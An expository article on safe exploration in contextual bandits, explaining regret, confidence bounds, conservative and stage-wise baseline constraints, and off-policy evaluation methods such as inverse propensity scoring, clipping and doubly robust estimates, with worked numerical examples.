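# Safe exploration in contextual bandits: learning without falling below a baseline policy

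## Contextual bandits and the cost of exploring

A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem. In each round, a learning algorithm sees some information about the situation (the context), picks one of several actions, and observes the reward of that action only. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns what each one pays only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives medical trials as the original application, and choosing news, advertisements and search results as prominent modern ones. In all of these, the algorithm learns by trying actions on real people, and a bad choice harms someone's health or wastes their time or money. Research on safe exploration studies how such an algorithm can learn while keeping its losses within a limit fixed beforehand, usually by comparison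 with the system already running.

### A search engine as a bandit

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, treat a search engine in this way. Round t has three steps:

1. A user types a query. A list of numbers that describes the query is the context xₜ.
2. The engine shows a ranked list of documents. The ranking is the action aₜ.
3. The user clicks on something, or on nothing. The clicks, on a scale from 0 to 1, are the reward rₜ.

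The engine never observes what the same user would have done with a different ranking, so it can score only the ranking it showed. In ordinary supervised learning, every training example comes with its right answer, so a learner can score any answer it might have given.

A policy π is a rule that gives, for each context x, an action or a probability π(a | x) for each action a. The engine's ranking model is a policy, and the model in service before any learning starts is the baseline policy. Write μ(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x. The policy value is then

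V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a) ],

where the expectation runs over the queries that users send. It is the average reward per query that the engine would collect if π chose every ranking.

Regret compares the learner with somebody who knows the best action in every context. After T rounds it is

R(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [ maxₐ μ(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ].

Suppose that for one popular query, ranking A gets a click with probability 0.25 and ranking B, the best available, with probability 0.30. Each showing of A adds 0.05 to the regret, so a thousand showings lose 50 clicks in expectation. Regret never decreases, so what matters is how fast it grows. A fixed policy that is wrong on some queries keeps losing the same average amount per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If a learner's choices get closer to the best ones over time, its regret grows more slowly than T and its average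 loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### Why the learner has to explore

An engine that always shows A cannot discover that B is better. Trying each once is not enough either. Suppose the engine shows A to one user and B to the next, and from then on shows whichever has the higher click rate so far. With probability 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, the first user clicks and the second does not. A's average then stays above zero while B's stays at zero, so the engine shows A, the worse ranking, forever. To avoid this, a learner must sometimes explore, which means picking an action that does not look best so far in order to get better evidence. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) describes the same problem in several common neural recommender designs, which learn from historical data without exploring and may get stuck in a suboptimal policy.

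*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) turned more than 500 classification datasets into bandit problems by hiding the loss of every label except the one the algorithm chose. A purely greedy learner, which never explores on purpose, came a close second overall. Different contexts led it to choose different actions, so it collected varied data anyway. On some datasets, though, it explored too little and did clearly worse than a more careful method, and in theory it can fail arbitrarily badly. Deliberate exploration protects against such failures, and a company that has not yet explored usually cannot tell whether its own problem is one where a greedy learner would do well.

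### Confidence bounds, with a coin

Most methods that explore with any care rely on confidence bounds, and a coin is enough to explain them. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability μ. Somebody flips it n times and records the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, gives a radius

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

such that the recorded share lies within r of μ with probability at least 1 − δ. The share minus r is the lower confidence bound and the share plus r the upper one.

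With δ = 0.05 and 60 heads in 100 flips, the radius is 0.136, so the bounds are 0.464 and 0.736, and a fair coin remains possible. With 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the radius falls to 0.043 and the bounds are 0.557 and 0.643, which exclude a fair coin. Requiring more certainty changes the radius less. At 100 flips, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases it only from 0.136 to 0.195.

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" describes the procedure, because the coin's μ is fixed while the bounds depend on the flips. If a thousand people each flipped the same coin 100 times and computed bounds with δ = 0.05, on average no more than 50 of them would get an interval that misses μ, and they couldn't tell this from their own flips. For ten coins, using δ/10 for each makes all ten intervals correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than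 the sum of their individual chances of failing. The formula also assumes that n was fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every flip and stops when they like the result needs wider bounds, which matters a good deal for learners that run indefinitely.

Small differences take many samples to detect. Slivkins proves that any decision rule needs more than 1/(4ε²) flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2 and be right 99% of the time in both cases. Halving the difference quadruples this minimum. For the two rankings above, Hoeffding's radius at δ = 0.05 shrinks to 0.025, half the gap between them, only after about 3,000 showings of each. Over those showings, A gets about 150 fewer clicks than B on this one query.

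### Three standard ways to explore

Epsilon-greedy picks the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε, and an action uniformly at random with probability ε. Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, write epsilon-greedy's expected regret per user as ε times the regret of a random action plus (1 − ε) times the regret of the action that currently looks best. The second term shrinks as the estimates improve, but the first stays constant unless ε is lowered.

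Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods compute an upper confidence bound on each action's reward and pick the action with the highest bound. A bound can be high because the action has done well or because the algorithm has rarely tried it, and both are reasons to try it. LinUCB, a widely used contextual version, assumes that expected reward is a linear function of known features, so it can also learn about similar queries from a click on one query.

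Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the unknown reward parameters and, as *Deep Bandits Show-Off* (2021) describes, updates it after each action and reward. In every round it draws one set of parameters from that distribution and plays the action that would be best if those parameters were correct. It therefore sometimes plays actions whose rewards are uncertain, but does so less often as the distribution narrows.

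Simplicity matters a lot in practice. Che and McInerney (the latter of Netflix) report that production recommenders often use epsilon-greedy or the cruder explore-then-commit. Explore-then-commit shows random items to all users for an initial period, then switches permanently to the learned policy. Both methods are easy to use with whatever machine-learning model a company already has.

### The losses come first

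Explore-then-commit makes all of its random choices at the beginning, so the losses from exploring come early. UCB methods and Thompson sampling use the data to decide what to explore, but they also explore most at the start, when they have the least data. Any action could still turn out to be excellent, so they try bad actions along with good ones. Better design can reduce this loss only so far. For K actions and T rounds, Slivkins shows that every algorithm has some problem on which its expected regret is at least a constant times √(KT), and UCB methods come within a logarithmic factor of that rate.

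As a rough example, suppose a company chooses among 10 actions and its existing system, the baseline, loses 0.05 clicks per round compared with the best action. Suppose also that the learner's regret after T rounds is exactly √(10T), ignoring constants and logarithms. After 1,000 rounds the learner has lost 100 clicks, while the baseline would have lost 50. The learner catches up at round 4,000 and is ahead from then on. This counts as a success in standard theory, because regret is judged by its growth over a long run, but until round 4,000 the company has fewer total clicks than the baseline would have earned.

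A live test at the American retailer Target followed the same early pattern, with a milder outcome. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, used LinUCB to choose and order seven recommendation modules out of 18 on product pages for almost two weeks. Their estimate of daily regret rose early and flattened after three days. They estimated regret from a model of user behaviour because nobody can observe the clicks that other layouts would have received. Over the whole test, click-through on the web was 4.9% higher than with the fixed layout, and items added to carts per visitor matched or beat the fixed layout throughout. So a learner can be well short of the best policy in its first days and still do no worse than the baseline. Target's fixed layout was the same for every product category, which left plenty of room for improvement. LinUCB does not guarantee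 this result, and the learner could have done worse than a stronger baseline during those first three days.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a manager at an invented company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point in time. She has read that standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first. The algorithm must explore to improve, but its early exploration could lose more than the company can bear. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, add that a learner that would eventually have overtaken the baseline is of no use if the manager switches it off before then. Che and McInerney note that new films and seasonal items may have only one or two weeks before interest fades, so early losses can make up a large part of the total.

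### Learning online and learning from logs

Everything so far describes online learning, in which the algorithm improves its policy while that policy chooses what users see. In offline learning, the engine keeps running the baseline, records queries, rankings and clicks, and trains a new policy on those logs. Training harms no user because nobody sees the new policy's choices. But Jagerman and colleagues point out that, because the logging policy does not change, rankings it avoids never appear in the data, however good they may be. Ten documents have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a baseline that always returns the same order for a query produces data on only one of them.

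More logs of the same kind do not solve this problem. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that a company that has run its baseline for years may know precisely how much reward it earns, but that those data may determine the unknown reward parameters only in the limited set of directions covered by the baseline's actions. New items have no logs at all. If the baseline randomises a little and records the probability of each choice, its logs can be used to estimate the value of other policies. Rath and colleagues, who rely on live tests, call offline comparison of bandit algorithms "inherently infeasible", which is therefore too strong as a general rule. But the estimates from randomised logs cannot cover actions that the baseline never takes. Offline training also does not guarantee that the new policy will do as well as the old one when it goes live.

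### Why the guarantee comes with a probability

A company would like a guarantee that the learner will never do worse than the baseline, but it can only have one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*: the algorithm produces its policies from random data, so the policies are random too. In the earlier example of rankings A and B, if the engine shows each to 100 users and adopts the one with more clicks, it will adopt A, the worse ranking, about one time in five. With 1,000 users each, it will do so about six times in a thousand. No finite number of users reduces this probability to zero, and when the engine adopts A after a lucky run, the evidence is of the same kind as when it correctly adopts B.

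A learner can meet a baseline guarantee with certainty by fixing the share of traffic it uses for experiments in advance. Clicks cannot be negative, so a search engine that sends a random tenth of its queries to experiments and the rest to the baseline keeps at least nine tenths of the baseline's expected clicks, whatever the experiments contain. This is an ordinary A/B test on a small share of traffic. Wu and colleagues consider it for their manager and find it inadequate, because identifying the best option can take too long when the top two are close, and stopping early forfeits part of the possible gain. Once the learner moves more traffic to a new action because of its results so far, the guarantee must account for the chance that those results are misleading.

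Safe exploration methods all try new actions while aiming not to perform worse than the policy already in use. They differ in the exact limit they set on performance and in whether it applies to each action or to the running total.

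## What "no worse than the baseline" can mean

The requirement that a learner do no worse than the current system can apply to each new policy put into service, to the total clicks earned so far, or to each individual user. Each version has a different formula, and a learner can satisfy one while violating another.

In round t, let uₜ = μ(xₜ, aₜ) be the expected reward of the learner's action, and let bₜ be the expected reward of the action the baseline would have taken in the same context. If the baseline picks its action at random, bₜ is the average over its possible choices.

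### The main forms of the guarantee

Jagerman and colleagues apply the guarantee to each change of policy. Their algorithm keeps one policy in service and should replace it only with a policy of at least equal value:

V(π_new) ≥ V(π_current).

At any given time, the algorithm provably avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The factor of 2 appears because either policy's confidence bounds may fail. The guarantee allows no loss in performance, but performance is averaged over all queries. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 on every query, and a new policy earns 0.6 on nine tenths of them and 0.05 on the rest. The new policy's value is 0.545, so deploying it is consistent with the guarantee, even though the result is much worse for one query in ten.

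The manager imagined by Wu and colleagues worries about the running total. Their cumulative constraint is

Σₛ₌₁ᵗ uₛ ≥ (1 − α) Σₛ₌₁ᵗ bₛ for every round t.

The budget is the left side minus the right side. It grows by αbₜ whenever the learner takes the baseline's action, and shrinks whenever the learner's action earns less than (1 − α)bₜ. The learner can therefore use the surplus from good rounds to cover shortfalls in later ones, as long as the budget never becomes negative.

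Garcelon and colleagues consider this too strict for many companies, where a manager looks at the figures every few days. They require the same inequality only at checkpoints, every m rounds, which gives the learner time to recover from a run of bad rounds. The learner needs some information about when the checks will come, because if they can come at any moment, it must satisfy the constraint in every round. The loosest version requires the inequality to hold only at the end. Wu and colleagues show that this improves the best possible worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor, but in their simulations an algorithm free to explore early did much better than one constrained throughout.

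A saved-up budget is little comfort to the patient who receives the bad treatment. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, have clinical trials in mind and require every single action to stay above a threshold slightly below the baseline's reward. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, write the threshold as a fraction:

uₜ ≥ (1 − α) bₜ for every round t.

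Summing the stage-wise inequalities over the rounds gives the cumulative constraint. A learner that satisfies the stage-wise constraint therefore also satisfies the cumulative one with the same α, but a learner can satisfy the cumulative constraint and still violate the stage-wise one in some rounds.

### Ten rounds, two orders

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 in every round and α = 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45. It takes the baseline's action for nine rounds and then tries a different action, which earns 0.05. Its total is 4.55, just above the 4.5 that the cumulative constraint requires. That constraint also held in every earlier round, because the learner was earning what the baseline earns. The stage-wise constraint fails in round 10, since 0.05 is below 0.45.

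If the bad round comes first, the total after ten rounds is still 4.55. But after round 1 the learner has only 0.05, and the cumulative constraint requires 0.45. Each later round at 0.5 reduces the shortfall by 0.05, so the learner doesn't meet the constraint until round 9.

| Constraint | Bad round last | Bad round first |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, every round | holds | fails in rounds 1 to 8 |
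| Cumulative, checked every 5 rounds | holds | fails at round 5 |
| Cumulative, checked at the end | holds | holds |
| Stage-wise | fails in round 10 | fails in round 1 |

The order of gains and losses matters because, under the cumulative constraint, the learner cannot count future rewards to offset current losses. This is restrictive because learners explore most at the start.

### What α and δ measure

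The slack α is the loss that the company accepts even when the guarantee holds. The failure probability δ is the chance that the guarantee does not hold. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 of 100 companies running the same algorithm should keep nine tenths of their baseline reward throughout. The guarantee does not limit how much the other five can lose.

The notation varies between papers. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) uses α for the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner must keep, so its α = 0.9 means the same as α = 0.1 here.

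The guarantee also depends on whether δ applies to each round or to all rounds together. Khezeli and Bitar define safety separately for each round, which allows an average of 50 unsafe rounds in every 1,000 when δ = 0.05. To cover all rounds together, the learner can divide δ among them, as with the ten coins earlier. Khezeli and Bitar point out that if the learner does this with a threshold of (1 − α) times the baseline's reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ it also satisfies the cumulative constraint at every round.

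Because α is a fraction, the permitted loss grows with time. In the example it is 0.05 clicks per round, or 5 clicks after 100 rounds and 50,000 after a million. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, that the total expected shortfall against the baseline stays nearly constant however long the learner runs. Their algorithm's bound on this shortfall grows only like (log T)², and the algorithm still competes with the best fixed strategy. But it observes the outcome of every option after each round, as an investor can look up the returns of shares she did not buy. A bandit learner lacks this information, which makes such a guarantee much harder to combine with learning.

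### Expected rewards and actual clicks

The formulas above use expected rewards, but a company earns actual clicks. Wu and colleagues first apply the constraint to actual rewards, comparing the learner's total with what the baseline would have collected in the same rounds. When rewards are random, they switch to expected rewards, because the constraint on actual rewards can fail by chance. Suppose the baseline's ranking gets a click with probability 0.5 and the learner's with probability 0.6, independently. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the learner gets no click in round 1 where the baseline would have got one. The constraint on actual clicks then fails, although the learner chose the better ranking. Nobody would notice the failure, because the engine showed only one of the two rankings.

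Comparing expected rewards removes the luck in individual rewards, so only the learner's choices count. Jagerman and colleagues define safety by the average reward actually received, but their proof concerns expected reward, so it does not rule out falling below the baseline through an unlucky run of clicks.

Over many thousands of clicks, luck mostly averages out. For one patient it does not, and Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore constrain the outcome itself. They study drug doses and require the toxicity that a patient actually experiences to stay below a fixed limit with probability at least 1 − δ. In their model, a stronger dose increases both the average toxicity and its random variation. Suppose the limit is 1, and a full dose has an average toxicity of 1 with a noise scale of 0.5. A rule about expected toxicity permits the full dose, although with symmetric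 noise about half of the patients would exceed the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano's condition is

strength × (average + noise scale × √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit,

where strength runs from 0 for no drug to 1 for a full dose. At δ = 0.05, this permits a strength of no more than 0.45. They use a separate failure probability for errors in estimating the average toxicity, since more data reduce those errors but do not make patients' responses any less variable.

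Some guarantees hold only in expectation, that is, on average over all possible outcomes. An algorithm can meet such a guarantee and still do very badly in some cases. For example, an algorithm might earn nothing for one company in ten and match the baseline for the other nine. Its expected total is 90% of the baseline's, so it satisfies the cumulative constraint in expectation with α = 0.1.

A high-probability guarantee is easier to convert into a guarantee in expectation. Wu and colleagues run their algorithm with a slightly smaller slack α′, chosen so that (1 − δ)(1 − α′) = 1 − α. The learner's expected total is then at least (1 − α) times the baseline's, even if the learner earns nothing whenever the high-probability guarantee fails. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, α′ is about 0.099, so the slack barely shrinks.

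### What the baseline is for

The baseline sets the standard for the learner's performance, although Kazerouni and colleagues mention that a plain number, such as a revenue target, could also do this. Unlike a number, the baseline also gives the learner a safe action in every round. The learner needs one when its budget is running short. Khezeli and Bitar observe that without assuming some kind of safe action, no algorithm can guarantee an arbitrary level of safety, because any action might fall below the threshold at the start. They give the learner one action with a known lower bound on its reward. Finally, the baseline produces data, both before the learner starts and whenever the learner falls back on it.

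Companies often have a policy that can do all three jobs, because they already had a way to choose search results or advertisements before they considered using a bandit. Moradipari and colleagues describe the baseline as a "past strategy" that has produced a large amount of data. In medicine, the standard treatment has a similar role.

Wu and colleagues define the baseline as one fixed action, while Kazerouni and colleagues define it as a policy whose action depends on the context. Many papers, including the recent *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), also assume that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward. This is plausible for a single action with years of records. For a contextual policy, the assumption is stronger than it seems, because the formulas use bₜ, the baseline's reward in the current context. A search engine's operators may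 know its overall click rate to three decimal places but still know little about the click rate for a query it has seen only twice. Wu, Kazerouni, Moradipari and their colleagues all give versions of their algorithms that estimate the baseline's reward during learning.

Kazerouni and colleagues also assume that the baseline's reward never falls below some positive minimum. If the baseline earns nothing, taking its action adds nothing to the budget. If rewards can be negative, a fractional constraint no longer makes sense. With α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns −1, the constraint would require at least −0.9, so the baseline itself would violate it. Even with positive rewards, the permitted loss depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which action is better, but it raises the baseline in the example from 0.5 to 1.5 and triples the permitted loss.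 Khezeli and Bitar avoid this by allowing a fixed loss per round. The problem is more serious when people only say which of two items they prefer, because such data determine only the differences between items, not their absolute levels. Deb and Ghavamzadeh (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, therefore score each item by its probability of beating the best one available and apply the (1 − α) constraint to those scores.

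A learner can meet this guarantee and still perform badly, because the baseline itself may be poor. If the baseline earns 0.1 where the best policy would earn 0.6, a learner with α = 0.1 counts as safe if it earns 0.09. A hospital that compares a new method with an outdated treatment is guaranteed only that its patients will do about as well as they did under that treatment. The company decides that the baseline's performance is acceptable, and no theorem in this field shows whether that decision is right.

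### How a safe learner can find out about new actions

Suppose a search engine's baseline always shows ranking A, the company permits no loss at all, and clicks on A carry no information about any other ranking. A learner can then hardly explore. Until it first shows something other than A, it has seen only clicks on A, so the probability q that it ever tries another ranking is the same whether the others are excellent or terrible. If they are all worse than A, the first try breaks the cumulative constraint, because there is no slack to absorb the loss. The guarantee has to hold in that case too, so q can be at most δ, the allowed failure probability. The learner therefore tries something new with probability at most δ even when every other ranking is better than A.

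Permitting a small fixed loss does not help much. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies learners that favour one of K actions over T rounds, without contexts. If the learner's expected regret against the favoured action never exceeds B, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least on the order of KT/B. Ignoring constants, with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, a learner that treats all actions alike can keep its regret to about 316 against each. Lowering its regret against the favoured action to 100 raises its regret against another to about 1,000. If B stays constant as T grows, the worst-case regret against every other action grows in proportion to T, so the learner may never find the better action.

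To learn more than this, a safe learner has to get its information from somewhere, and the argument above shows which conditions can change.

The company can use the slack α to permit losses that grow with time. In the ten-round example, nine rounds of the baseline build up a budget of 0.45. An untried action cannot earn less than 0, so it can reduce the budget by at most 0.45, and the learner can safely try it in round 10 without knowing anything about it. With α = 0.01, the learner must play the baseline for 99 rounds before the same trial. Much of the theory of budget-based methods concerns how this waiting affects regret.

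Under the stage-wise constraint, earning extra reward beforehand does not help, because an untried action might earn 0 and the learner may never go below 0.45. The learner needs a model that lets it use the results of one action to predict the reward of another. Khezeli and Bitar assume that an action is a mixture of treatments and that its expected reward is linear in the amounts. A mixture of 90% baseline treatment and 10% new treatment then earns at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, provided that the new treatment alone would earn at least 0. The mixture is therefore safe to try, and patients' responses to it give some information about the new treatment. But the new treatment has only a tenth of its full effect in the mixture, so estimating that effect to a given precision takes about a hundred times as many patients as testing the new treatment alone. The safety argument also depends on the linear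 model, because if the two drugs interact, the mixture could be worse than either alone.

With a model of rewards, a learner can sometimes estimate the reward of an untried ranking without any slack. Suppose rewards are linear in known features, and ranking C's features lie halfway between those of A and B. If the baseline shows A and B, the learner can use their rewards to estimate C's. It can't use them to estimate the reward of a ranking with a feature that neither A nor B has.

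The remaining possibility is a baseline that randomizes among actions. If the baseline shows ranking B to one user in twenty, the company can collect data on B by running the baseline, without performing any worse than it. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, assume that the baseline takes every action with probability at least p. Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner, and doubles the learner's share each time the data indicate that the baseline is doing badly. Its expected total loss against the baseline is at most 1 over the whole run, and its regret against the best fixed action is at most about √T/p. This does not contradict Lattimore's result, where the baseline always takes the same action. Some dependence of the regret on p is unavoidable, and if the baseline never takes certain actions, the regret bound applies only against the best of the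 actions it does take.

Jagerman and colleagues' deployment guarantee, which has no slack, also depends on a randomised baseline. A company that adds random choices to a fixed baseline usually lowers its value, and the guarantee does not cover this loss because it is measured against the randomised baseline.

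## Estimating a new policy from the baseline's records

Suppose a search engine's baseline policy ignores the query and shows ranking A with probability 0.9 and ranking B with probability 0.1. A gets a click 50% of the time and B 70% of the time, so the baseline's value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. A policy that always shows B would have a value of 0.7. The company knows neither click rate, but it has the baseline's logs. Off-policy evaluation uses those logs to estimate the new policy's value before the company deploys it.

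### Weighting the logged rewards

Each row of the log holds a context x, the action a that the baseline took, the reward r and the propensity p. The plain average of the rewards estimates the baseline's own value, because each action appears in the log as often as the baseline takes it. To estimate the value of another policy π, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) multiplies each reward by an importance weight, π(a | x)/p, before averaging:

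V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ] rᵢ.

In the example, a row with B gets weight 1/0.1 = 10 and a row with A gets weight 0. Each row with B represents ten users, because the baseline showed B to one user in ten.

The proof that this works takes one line. Write π₀(a | x) for the baseline's probabilities. In context x, the expected weighted reward is

Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × μ(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a).

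The baseline's probabilities cancel, and averaging over contexts gives V(π). The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over all the logs the baseline might have produced is exactly V(π). It doesn't need a model of how rewards depend on the context. The cancellation works only if π₀(a | x) is above zero wherever π(a | x) is, a condition called overlap or common support.

Unbiased estimates can be noisy. In the example, the weighted reward is 10 with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.7 and its variance is 6.51. If the company ran the new policy itself, the variance of each reward would be only 0.21, so it needs 31 times as many logged rounds for the same precision. Part of the noise comes from variation in how often the baseline shows B. If it shows B 120 times in 1,000 rounds instead of the expected 100, and 84 of those users click, the estimate is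 0.84 even though B's click rate in the log is exactly 0.7. The variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so estimates are noisier for actions the baseline rarely takes.

### A lower bound on the new policy's value

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate is risky when the estimates are this noisy. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) compared selection methods on 110 simulated problems, each a choice among a poor baseline and three alternatives. Choosing by the highest IPS estimate sometimes led to a policy worse than the baseline, while ranking the policies by their confidence bounds never did.

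Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, build on a bound that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, the empirical Bernstein inequality. Let X̄ be the average of the n weighted rewards, S² their sample variance, and b the largest value that a weighted reward could take. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ X̄ − √( 2 S² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

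The variance term, with the square root, covers the ordinary noise in an average. "Empirical" means that S² comes from the data, so the company doesn't need to know the true variance. The range term, with b, protects against rare large values that may not have appeared yet, so b has to be the largest possible weighted reward, not the largest in the log. With rewards of at most 1, b is at most 1 divided by the smallest propensity.

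Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the coin's bounds, would subtract b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). This term shrinks only like 1/√n, while the term containing b in the empirical Bernstein bound shrinks like 1/n and soon matters little. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that, for importance-weighted estimates in general, Bernstein-type bounds are usually tighter because they depend on the average squared weight, whereas Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the worst-case weight.

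With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Using the expected mean and variance in the example, the calculation after 1,000 rounds is

0.7 − 0.219 − 0.086 = 0.395.

That is well below the baseline's 0.52, although B is much better. After 10,000 rounds, the two deductions are 0.069 and 0.009, and the lower bound is 0.622.

The company also needs an upper bound on the baseline's value, which it gets by adding the two terms instead of subtracting them. The baseline's own weights all equal 1, so its variance is 0.25 and its b is 1. Its upper bound falls below B's lower bound after about 3,100 rounds, when both are near 0.547. By then the baseline has earned about 560 fewer clicks than the new policy would have. These figures use expected values, so the bounds could cross earlier or later in a real log. Jagerman and colleagues' formula for their Safe Exploration Algorithm sets b to the largest reward divided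 by the smallest propensity. Applying it to both policies here would delay the crossing to about 3,800 rounds.

A company can save time by bounding the difference between the two policies directly. Each row contributes its weighted reward minus its plain reward, which is 9 for a click on B and −1 for a click on A. The lower bound on the average difference rises above zero after about 2,200 rounds. Only one bound has to hold, so the chance of error is also lower, at most δ instead of 2δ.

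### Clipping large weights

A very small propensity in one subgroup can make the bound too loose to be useful for the whole population. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. The weights are 5 for most treated patients and 1,000 for those in the high-risk group. Suppose that group is 1% of patients and the treatment helps half of all patients. Even after 10,000 patients, the bound's range term alone is 0.86, which is larger than the value being estimated.

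Clipping replaces every weight above a limit M with M. With M = 5, the range term falls to 0.004, while the expected estimate falls by only about 0.005. If rewards cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the clipped value is also a lower bound on the true value. This does not hold for upper bounds.

The clipping limit must be chosen without using the data that goes into the bound. Thomas and colleagues choose it with a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. They tested this on a simulated control problem in which a policy takes up to 20 actions in a row, so up to 20 weights are multiplied together. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 runs was 316. Without clipping, the empirical Bernstein inequality gave a lower bound of −129,703 for a quantity between 0 and 1. With clipping,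 the bound was 0.154, against an average of 0.191. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) supports clipping on theoretical grounds. It proves that errors of the unclipped estimator can shrink at only a polynomial rate in some cases.

Clipping helps much less when no weight is extreme. In the A/B example, every non-zero weight is 10, so clipping at 5 halves the expected estimate to 0.35. The new policy would never pass, however long the log. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested clipping limits of 5, 10 and 50 on problems where no weight could exceed 50, and the median change in error was zero at every limit.

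### Self-normalising and doubly robust estimates

Self-normalised IPS divides the sum of weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n. With 84 clicks on 120 showings of B, the estimate is 840/1,200 = 0.70, which is B's click rate in the log. This removes the noise from how often the baseline showed B, and in the example it reduces the variance to about a third. The estimate can never exceed the largest reward, whereas a plain IPS estimate can. However, self-normalised IPS has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and the empirical Bernstein bound does not apply because the estimate is no longer an average of independent terms. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that is also bounded but is linear like plain IPS. In the paper's experiments, it did better than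 ordinary self-normalised IPS, especially when the model of the baseline's probabilities was wrong.

Another way to reduce noise is to predict the rewards. The direct method fits a model r̂(x, a) to the logged rewards and averages its predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. It needs no propensities and has little variance, but if the model is wrong, more data of the same kind may not correct it. Doubly robust estimation starts from these predictions and uses IPS to correct their errors:

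V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/pᵢ] (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

This estimator is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the model comes from other data, however bad the model is. It is also unbiased if the model is correct, even with wrong propensities, which is why it is called doubly robust. If the model predicts 0.7 for B, the variance falls from 6.51 to 2.1, because only the difference between the reward and the prediction is weighted by 10. A poor prediction of 0.5 still lowers the variance to 2.46.

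The correction can be negative, so the argument that clipping only lowers an estimate no longer holds. Sakhi and colleagues exclude doubly robust estimates from their bounds for a similar reason, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues derive bounds that cover them and stay valid under repeated checking. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that the fitted model may never stabilize when the policy that collects the data keeps changing, and argues that avoiding an unstable model can matter as much as using a good one.

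### Tighter bounds

Sakhi and colleagues replace clipping with a gradual reduction called logarithmic smoothing. It turns each weighted reward X into ln(1 + λX)/λ, where a larger λ reduces large values more. The lower bound is the average of these reduced rewards minus ln(1/δ)/(λn). Their experiments use λ = 1/√n, so with 1,000 rounds a weighted reward of 10 counts as 8.7. On one dataset with 16,384 logged rows, this bound was within 3.5% of the true value, while the empirical Bernstein bound with clipping was 14% away and a bound for self-normalised IPS was 26% away.

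The choice of method makes a large difference in the A/B example:

| Lower bound for "always B" | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Rounds until it passes the baseline's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.31 | 0.58 | 5,800 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.39 | 0.62 | 3,100 |
| Empirical Bernstein, doubly robust with a correct model | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1,800 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1,800 |

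All four rows use δ = 0.05, expected values and the same upper bound for the baseline.

Much of the recent work derives bounds from betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the observations will average more than some number m. If the true mean is m, the bets are fair, so the gambler's money reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. When it reaches 1/δ, statisticians can rule out m. Better bets rule out more values and give a tighter bound. *STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates the gambler's target during the betting to get tighter intervals from a fixed-size sample.

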